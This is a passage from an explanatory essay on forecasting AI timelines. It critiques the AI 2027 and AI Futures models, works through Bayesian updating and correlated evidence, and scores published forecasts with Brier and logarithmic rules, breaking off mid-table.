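Separately, the caption of a graph on the AI 2027 website said that each doubling of the time horizon was 15% easier than the last, but the simulations used 10%. Lifland also confirmed to titotal that the model had not produced the curve. The AI Futures Project later discovered that its drawing code had mistakenly made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier. The group apologised and published a revised graph that included real model runs. The error mattered for checking the forecast,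 because *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that horizons had kept pace with the model's central run but progressed at only 0.66 times the pace of the mis-drawn curve.

The forecasters' preferred version of the model started from an estimate of when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed an S-curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use it. The forecasters had entered their own dates, which they said the curve had informed. A reader who saw the chart could easily have thought the simulation calculated the date from the data.

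### One parameter, 22 years

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's trend as a function of effective compute. It also accounts for AI speeding up research, slower growth in compute and staff, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The AI Futures Project says only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

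With Lifland's inputs, the median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085. The new model's date for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old model's. Again, changes to the model moved the date more than new evidence did.

Thomas Kwa of METR observes that a single parameter can move the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. This "doubling difficulty growth factor", d, is how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes relative to the one before. If d is 1, growth is exponential, and if d is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last. A simplified version, in months instead of compute, starts at 16 hours with a first doubling of 5 months:

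| d | Time to a working month | Time to ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19 months | 83 months |
| 1 | 17 months | 51 months |
| 0.92 | 15 months | 36 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months |

The parameter has little effect on a forecast for a nearby threshold but a very large effect on one for a distant threshold, so the running claim depends on it much less than a forecast of the Automated Coder does.

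Past data provide little evidence about d. The main argument for a value below 1 is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This suggests that growth must speed up eventually, but not when. Lifland estimated d by comparing how hard he thought various doublings would be. Comparing the step from one hour to four with the step from one week to four implied a d of about 0.93. Comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. He chose a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly, and he doesn't consider his intuitions strong evidence.

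### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update shortened the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months, a change supported by evidence, and lowered the threshold from a three-year to a one-year horizon, which was a judgement. At a steady doubling rate, the lower threshold alone would bring the date forward by about seven months.

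By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted a quantity with a clearer threshold. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* favors coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

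The threshold matters less in this model. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. But the date now depends heavily on current uplift, and estimates of it differ widely. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average uplift of 4, which implies September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks selection effects biased those figures downward. The top of that range would put the date in May 2029.

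Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave him almost the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. The three forecasters used the same model, adjusted its output by judgement, and arrived at medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

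In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues changed their approach again. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Extrapolating recent progress in research taste linearly gives July or September 2027, while extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report exponentially gives mid-2028. The group had used three main anchors within a year. It gave good reasons for each change, but a forecast whose method is still changing this fast should have a wider range than any one version of the model produces.

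### A model with fewer inputs

Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and built an alternative with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It doesn't use time horizons. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-curve in effective compute:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = v × ln(effective compute / E)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with capability. People do only the remaining tasks, so their work speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks automated. This factor is 2 when f is 50% and 100 when f is 99%. Kwa chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates everything. His median date for 99% automation was late 2032.

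In a rough calculation, the forecast date depends more on v than on the share of tasks AI could do at the start. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Going from the middle of that range to 99% requires the logarithm of effective compute to rise by 5.1/v. At his starting rates, software improves 5-fold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If those rates lasted, AI would reach 99% at the start of 2029 with his lowest value of 1/v, 1.5, and in the spring of 2034 with his highest, 4.2. Varying the starting share from 25% to 50%, with 1/v in the middle of its range, moves the date by only about 15 months.

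In the full simulation, which adds feedback from automation and slower growth in compute, v is still one of the two inputs that matter most, along with the rate at which software improvements become harder to find. Kwa calls his input values "basically educated guesses" and puts little weight on the exact date. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

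He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. The first exception matters a lot, because it covers the case in which growth in compute and staff slows and companies find no new way to improve their models.

### Exposed assumptions or false precision?

The AI Futures Project defends its models on the grounds that the alternative is intuition alone, which is harder for others to examine. The critique of AI 2027 is good evidence for this defence. titotal could find the speed-up bug, a nine-month error, because the group had published its code. Nobody could have found such an error in an intuitive forecast. Readers can also substitute their own assumptions. *The practical value of flawed models* gives an example. Its writer, who admired the critique, had already set the probability of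 the superexponential curve to about zero because it looked suspicious.

titotal objects that a casual reader will see the data and graphs and assume that the forecast is rigorous. METR's record then had only 11 data points, too few to support a model with six or more parameters, and the ranges in AI 2027 still greatly understated the uncertainty. titotal would rather people made plans that work however AI develops. The AI Futures Project agrees with that advice but says it is hard to apply without probabilities, because no plan suits every possible future. Both sides have a point, and how far the objection applies to a particular forecast depends on which inputs are driving the date.

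A sensitivity analysis can show this. The forecaster fixes one input at each end of its range, lets the others vary as before, and records what happens to the result. For the simulation of month-long projects by the end of 2029, where the overall probability was 59%, this gives:

| Input | Range | Probability at the pessimistic end | At the optimistic end | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
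| Horizon in April 2026 | 8 to 32 hours | 52% | 65% | Mostly measurement |
| Doubling time | 7 to 3.6 months | 37% | 70% | Measurement, if the trend lasts |
| Gap between test and work | 33 to 1.5 | 40% | 70% | A few conflicting comparisons |
| Chance that growth lasts | 0.5 to 0.9 | 42% | 75% | Judgement |

The 59% is partly a summary of data and partly the forecaster's opinion. The measured inputs did not move the answer most, but the last row was not the only one that mattered. More tests of Mythos Preview would hardly help her improve the forecast, but a good study of the gap would.

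Changing one input at a time can make a forecast seem more robust than it is. Changing only the doubling time, to 7 months, leaves a probability of 37%, and changing only the gap, to 33, leaves 40%, but making both changes lowers the probability to below 1%. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential AI forecasting models adversarially, as is done with climate models, and changing inputs together would be a good place to start.

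The range of values tested also matters. The AI 2027 write-up said that changing the assumed maximum score on RE-Bench made little difference to its S-curve forecast, but the maximums tested ran from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the 1.5 that the AI needed to reach. titotal pointed out that with a maximum of 1.4, the AI would never reach 1.5.

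## Combining evidence and revising the probability

The forecaster will have to revise her 59% probability for month-long projects when new evidence arrives, and evidence about AI often comes in batches. A new model comes with a dozen benchmark scores, a statement from its developer and a week of commentary from other forecasters. Before revising her probability, she has to work out how much of this is new evidence.

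### When likelihood ratios multiply

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and three results each favor it by 3 to 1. If the forecaster can multiply the ratios, the combined ratio is 27, and her odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. But if all three results reflect one underlying fact, such as a change in training that raised three scores together, she can use the ratio of 3 only once, and her probability rises to 0.25.

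The general rule comes from adding one result at a time:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

The same equation holds for ¬H, so the ratio for the second result must use its probabilities given the first result. These equal the original probabilities only if the two results are independent given that the claim is true and given that it is false. The results need not be independent overall. Scores on two good tests will be correlated because a capable model will do well on both, and this correlation is no reason to discount either score.

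Often she won't know whether the results share a cause. Suppose each of three scores has a 0.9 chance of being high if the claim is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. There is also some chance that the developer trained the model for all three benchmarks at once, so that the scores are either all high or all low:

| Chance of a shared cause | Combined ratio | Posterior from a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
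| 0 | 27 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 14 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 9 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 3 | 0.25 |

Even a 10% chance of a shared cause halves the ratio, almost entirely because it makes the three results more likely if the claim is false. Three independent false alarms have a probability of 0.027, and a small chance of one shared false alarm doubles that. She can check for this by asking how much the second result would surprise her if the claim were false and she had already seen the first.

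High scores on different coding benchmarks are often not independent evidence. Most of these benchmarks use tasks that a program can grade, and developers train models on tasks of the same kind, so high scores on several of them may all result from that training. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's task suite share many tasks, so a model that does well on both has not passed two independent tests. METR also supplies most of the public data on time horizons, so one mistake in its methods could affect much of that data.

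A forecaster can also count a single model twice. The AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time in April 2026, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This is legitimate if he was responding to something the horizon doesn't measure, such as the quality of the code. If he was mainly impressed by the length of the tasks it finished, he counted the same success twice.

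### Experts who read the same report

Some of the forecasters who relied on METR's study of Anthropic had also discussed it with one another. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, thanked Greenblatt for help with her modeling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Their forecasts are therefore not independent evidence, because they rely on the same report and, to some extent, on shared discussion.

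Statisticians have a formula for the value of experts whose errors go together. If n equally accurate experts make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, ten experts are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth fewer than 1.7.

Readers who check a report add some evidence. Suppose the report favors a claim by 3 to 1, and each reader who looks hard for a serious mistake and finds none contributes an independent factor of 1.2. Three such readers raise the ratio to about 5 to 1, whereas counting them as three new reports would raise it to 81 to 1.

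Different methods used by one team can also depend on the same source. Lifland and colleagues supported their November forecast with a set of simple extrapolations. One extended the recent pace of progress, which METR had estimated from Anthropic's data, and another extended Anthropic's graph of the share of its research that AI had automated. If Anthropic's account of its own research is too optimistic, both extrapolations give dates that are too early.

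### Results that somebody chose to publish

Suppose a company tests a model on ten benchmarks. As before, each score independently has a 0.9 chance of being high if the claim is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. The company publishes three high scores. If it had named those three benchmarks in advance, the likelihood ratio would be 27, which would raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.75. If it picked the three best scores afterward, a reader learns only that at least three of the ten were high. The probability of that is almost 1 if the claim is true and 0.62 if it is false, so the ratio is about 1.6 and the same prior rises only to 0.15.

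The seven missing scores may matter even more. The reader can infer that they were low if the company always publishes every high score, which would be strong evidence against the claim, but not if it always publishes exactly three scores. It helps to check which benchmarks the company reported for its previous model, since it may have dropped one because the new score was disappointing.

Selection does less harm when readers know about it. METR, for example, kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted METR's report and to say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic said it removed only what could help other developers. If so, it had most reason to remove details of methods that work, so the redactions may have hidden more evidence for METR's conclusion than against it, but outsiders can't check this.

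### Why expected future credence equals present credence

Suppose the forecaster is about to learn whether E is true. H is either true along with E or true without it, so:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(¬E) × P(H | ¬E)

The right-hand side is the average of her two possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she plans to revise by Bayes' theorem, this average has to equal her current credence.

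People break this rule easily. For example, someone might give a claim a probability of 20%, think the next big release is 80% likely to be strong, and say that a strong release would raise her probability to 30%. The strong release alone contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the weighted average of her possible later probabilities, so that average exceeds 0.2 even if a weak release would take her to zero. If she is confident about the 80% and the 30%, her probability today should be at least 24%. If she is instead confident about the 20% and the 80%, a strong release can't take her above 25%.

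In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. He noticed that many people became much more worried when they tried GPT-4, although some of them had fully expected AI to keep improving. He thought later models would have the same effect unless people accounted for the expected improvement in advance.

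In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. But a distant model feels abstract, so she may guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise her probability only to 20%, which gives 18% today. In principle, someone could exploit this mistake. She would agree now to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. She expects to value the ticket at $20 by then, but she will actually value it at $50.

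Carlsmith made this kind of mistake himself. In an earlier report, he estimated a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that the advanced AI that could cause it would be developed. Together these imply a risk of about 8% once such AI exists. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science and strategy, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would justify, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

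He also uses the rule to limit how likely a large rise in credence can be. If there is a chance q that a credence of p will rise to x times its present value, that possibility contributes q × x × p to the average. The average must equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. Someone who gives a capability a 1% chance must therefore think it at most 10% likely that she will ever raise that to 10%.

She can still predict the direction of her next revision under this rule. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger is 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead and thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she estimates her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign will say so. She is therefore 80% sure that she will see no sign and that her estimate will rise to 10%. This is coherent because there is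 a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her estimate will fall to zero.

The simulation of month-long projects has the same structure. The forecaster gave growth a 0.7 chance of lasting and gave the claim a probability of 0.84 if growth lasted. She should therefore think it 70% likely that her credence will rise gradually toward 0.84 and 30% likely that it will fall sharply.

### When the forecaster changes her model

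The rule of expected credence applies to someone who will revise by Bayes' theorem and trusts her future judgment. Carlsmith mentions someone who is afraid of flying and knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate now to match.

People also don't have a complete set of probabilities in their heads. Someone asked how likely it is that the next president will be a potato might say 1 in 10^50, think for another second, and change it to 1 in 10^40. Her estimate is now ten billion times higher without any new evidence, but she hasn't made an important mistake. If an old estimate was wrong, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to a better one, without trying to keep the new estimate close to the old.

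This is good advice, but a forecaster who followed it at every revision would never be held accountable for her priors. To decide when to follow it, it helps to check how improbable the result was under the old model. Lifland and colleagues' model, for example, had given the speed-up they inferred from METR's report a probability below 4%. Suppose they had been 90% sure of that model and had given 10% to some unknown flaw that would make the result 40% likely. The flaw would then have a posterior probability of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.036), or 53%. With numbers like these, they were right to look for errors in the model as well as revise within it.

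### Greenblatt's two revisions

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August, after the release of GPT-5, he lowered these to 15% and 45%. The first change implies evidence of about 1.9 to 1 against automation by 2029, and the second implies evidence of only about 1.2 to 1 against automation by 2033. He moved half of the ten points he took from the years before 2029 to the next four years.

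The main news was that a very fast year had not happened. If Greenblatt had thought such a year 25% likely, then lowering his probability from 25% to 15% without one means that he would have raised it to 55% with one, because 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.25. That seems reasonable for someone who had found the arguments for a fast year fairly compelling. If he had thought such a year only 10% likely, he would have had to raise his probability to 115% after one, which is impossible, so a fall to 15% would have been too large.

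Some of the evidence supported a higher probability. Horizons had doubled faster in 2025 than in 2024, when each doubling took about 185 days. Greenblatt took this as a reason to expect fairly fast progress to continue, though he noted that it could have been a single jump when o3 came out. But automation by 2029 would have required much faster progress. To reach a one-month horizon at 80% success by the start of 2028, horizons would have had to double every 96 days. He thought this was about 25% likely, and he expected full automation to take well over a year after that. His revision was proportionate, though 15% was perhaps still a little high.

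A reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of GPT-5, since OpenAI might have designed it to match competitors cheaply rather than to be as capable as possible. This is a fair point about selection, because companies choose which models to release. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of his revision came from the year as a whole, and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up.

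He changed his estimate again in early 2026. In his later essay for Redwood Research, he gave full automation by the same deadline, the end of 2028, a probability of perhaps 26%. His headline figure of just under 30% is for a slightly easier milestone. The rise from 15% to 26% means the new evidence favored the claim by about 2 to 1, and it returned him almost exactly to his original estimate. This doesn't make the August revision a mistake, because someone at 15% can coherently give up to a 58% chance of reaching 26% later.

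Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations, but he treated that alone as weak evidence, since some models are bound to do so. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded the expectations he had formed after seeing those two. Comparing it with those updated expectations is right because successive models from one company share methods, so a later model is new evidence only to the extent that its performance couldn't be predicted from the earlier ones. He also avoided double-counting the research speedup from more useful AI, which his timelines already assumed.

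Part of the change was to his model. He had expected horizons on software tasks that are easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. He had overlooked that easy checking helps both when developers train an AI on such tasks and when the AI repeatedly tests and repairs its own work. But much AI research is hard to check, and he saw AI's judgment improving more slowly than its other skills, so a ratio of 2 seems about right.

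### Cotra's revision

Cotra changed her forecast much more. In January, her 20th percentile, median and 80th percentile for the year-end horizon were 15, 24 and about 40 hours. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with roughly these percentiles gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. Seven weeks later, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. If her credence in this was at least 0.5, the evidence must have favored it by at least about 100 to 1, and in January she should have given herself at most a 2% chance of raising her credence that far. Her real forecast may have had a thicker upper tail, but even if she had given more than 100 hours a 5% chance, the evidence would have to favor it by at least 19 to 1.

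The measured horizon of Opus 4.6 can't account for this. Her January median implies that the horizon doubles about every 5.7 months, starting from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes. At that pace, a model released two and a half months later would have a horizon of 6.5 hours. Reaching 100 hours by the end of the year requires a doubling every 3 months, which would give the same model a horizon of 8.6 hours. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of one doubling, the estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 favors the faster pace by only 1.3 to 1. If that estimate is accurate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 36 hours by the end of December at the long-run pace of one doubling every 207 days, or to 68 hours at one doubling every 131 days.

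The rest of the revision came from less direct evidence, such as the browser and the C compiler that AI agents had built. But Cotra noted that such projects have much more exact specifications than METR's tasks, so they are only partly relevant to METR's measure. She also argued that most month-long projects may be bundles of shorter tasks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing up the work. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. The argument doesn't depend on anything that happened in February, so any change it made to her forecast was a correction to the January one.

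That forecast was probably too narrow. Two weeks later, METR reported that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Extending Opus 4.5's horizon at that pace gives 40 hours, which was her 80th percentile, so she had given only a 20% chance to progress at that pace or faster.

If the working week that Faisal reports for November means 40 hours and the recent pace continues, the horizon will end the year at around 50 hours, midway between 24 and 100 hours on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough, because Kinniment and colleagues had changed the tasks by then and because Cotra's March guess referred to the true horizon, which she doubted METR could measure. Cotra was right to raise her estimate, but a median of 50 to 70 hours would have been more proportionate to the evidence.

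### Repeated errors in one direction

Cotra called her March essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction may have a biased method, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the errors are independent. If the forecaster's method is unbiased, each outcome has a 50% chance of falling above the median forecast, and five independent outcomes will all do so only 3% of the time. If a biased method would put 80% of outcomes above the median, five independent outcomes above it favor bias by about 10 to 1 and raise a prior of 0.2 for bias to 0.72. If the five outcomes were benchmark scores from one year, all raised by the same advance in training, they count as one outcome, so the ratio is only 1.6 and the probability of bias rises to 0.29.

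Individual forecasters' published records contain large errors in both directions. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported that she had overestimated 2025 progress on almost every benchmark she had forecast. She had also expected AI companies' annualized revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. A low starting figure may explain part of that gap. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%. Yet by November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of that scenario. Todd found that forecasters as a group had expected too little, but a higher median would correct only some of these errors, so the best response is a wider range.

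A forecaster who finds a steady bias should correct for it immediately. If outcomes have typically been twice her medians and her method hasn't changed, she should double her next median before publishing it. But a long run of upward revisions doesn't prove bias, because someone who allows for a sudden stop in growth should expect many small rises and perhaps one large fall. In the simulation of month-long projects, if growth continues as expected through 2027, her probability should rise from 0.59 to about 0.7. If it has reached 0.84 by then and nothing in the results surprised her, either her first estimate was too low or her new one is too high.

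## Scoring forecasts after the fact

In 2030, we will be able to check whether AI completed month-long software projects by the deadline, but that one outcome won't show whether 0.59 was a good probability. A careful forecaster who gives many claims a probability of 0.59 should expect about four in ten of them to be false. To judge her, we need many of her forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

### Calibration and scoring rules

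Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often those forecasts come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a hundred claims a 70% chance each, about 70 of them will come true. But calibration doesn't guarantee that forecasts are informative. If half of all AI milestones arrive on time, someone who gives every milestone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about which ones will be on time. Statisticians use the term "resolution" for the ability to distinguish the milestones that will arrive on time from those that won't.

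The Brier score covers both qualities. It is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

In the next table, 50 of 100 milestones arrive on time. The second and third forecasters both favor the same 50 milestones, of which 40 arrive, while 10 of the other 50 do. They differ only in how confident they are:

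| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Each Brier score is 0.25 plus the calibration error minus the resolution. Overconfidence slightly worsens the third forecaster's Brier score, but it removes most of her advantage on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores 1 under the Brier rule and infinity under the logarithmic rule.

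Both rules reward honesty. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof for the Brier score. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the score she should expect is:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she reports what she believes. Statisticians call such a rule proper. The plain distance between p and x is not a proper score, because someone who believes the probability is 0.59 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.41 for claiming to be certain.

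If two people forecast the same event, the difference between their logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their views. If one gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other gave it 0.2, the outcome favors the first view by 3 to 1.

### A 7% forecast that came true

Todd gave a 7% chance that by December 2027 AI would solve a problem of the same rank as the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one of the seven.

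Todd gave a 7% probability to an event that happened, so his Brier score is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The outcome favors the 50% forecast over his by about 7 to 1. He calls his estimate "woefully off", though 7% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 7% probability will happen.

Most other forecasters did no better. ESPAI's median date for such a problem was about 2054. That alone doesn't determine a probability for 2026, but a respondent in December 2024 who had that median, and who thought the event equally likely in each year that it hadn't yet happened, would have given it about a 4.5% chance of happening by the end of 2026, for a Brier score of 0.91. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

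The score also depends on what counts as solving a problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a version of this question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A solution counts only once the Clay Institute recognises it, which won't happen until at least two years after publication, so a proof from autumn 2026 can't count by the end of 2027. If Todd's 7% was his answer to this question, as the matching date suggests, its official Brier score will be 0.005.

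Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, noticed the two-year rule and explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that it allowed him to go down to 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median of either the experts or the superforecasters. His 2% will get an excellent official score because he read the rules carefully, but mathematics advanced much faster than that forecast would suggest to anyone who hadn't read them.

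### The record so far

LEAP is the best designed of the recent comparisons because it puts the same dated questions to different groups about once a month. Its members include more than 330 computer scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy researchers, 60 superforecasters, and a large sample of the public.

All three groups have underestimated progress on benchmarks. In spring 2026, their median forecasts for the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters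 Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Another group did much better on 2025. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 or soon after. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened. The next table sets some of those beside other forecasts:

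| Forecast | Source | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
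| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |

Respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, to rise faster than they did. Some had reasoned that companies train specifically for this benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they are in the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the forecasts were still too high. Part of the explanation may be that all the models it had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more than all of them combined.

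Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more optimistic than most but still far too low. He attributes errors like this partly to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends, and he says he gave too little weight to further acceleration. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. Measured in odds, progress on FrontierMath sped up sharply. The best score rose from about a quarter at the end of 2024, just after OpenAI announced o3, to about 40% a year later, which roughly doubled the odds. The rise to 94% by September 2026 multiplied them by more than 20.

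For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range or was on course to. The other two predicted slower progress than occurred. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

*AI 2027* gives dates rather than probabilities, so it can't get a Brier score. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. They averaged over categories of prediction to get their figure of 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. They considered those figures less informative, but published all the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so readers can try their own weights. The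 choice of average changes the projected dates. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, their estimate from July 2026, it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. The scenario was too fast overall by either figure, although OpenAI's annualized revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's forecast for 2025.

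### How many questions it takes

Telling two fairly good forecasters apart takes hundreds of questions. Imagine events that each have a true chance of about 50%. One forecaster always states the true chance and the other is always off by d. By the formula for the expected Brier score, the first has an average advantage of d², while luck typically shifts the difference on a single question by about d. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, we need about (2.8 × d/d²)² independent questions, or 7.8/d²:

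| Second forecaster's error | Average gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 780 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 90 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.02 between a forecaster and market prices, and that a gap of 0.01 takes about four times as many, or roughly 1,400. The second figure is higher than the 780 given here because they assume that luck matters as much when the gap is small as when it is large.

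Real gaps are often this small. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that on 1,499 questions Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, while GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. The AI Digest survey had only 11 questions, and one was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the risk category it was about. On three others, the median respondent gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its own models, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score on these three is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to show that the respondents had no skill.

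Questions about AI are also correlated, since one advance in training can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks. By the formula for experts with correlated errors, any number of questions with a correlation of ρ count for at most 1/ρ independent ones. If the correlation is 0.1, all the benchmark questions about one year count for at most ten independent questions, so collecting the equivalent of 200 would take at least 20 years.

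Larger disagreements take fewer questions, but correlation still limits what they show. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

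| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
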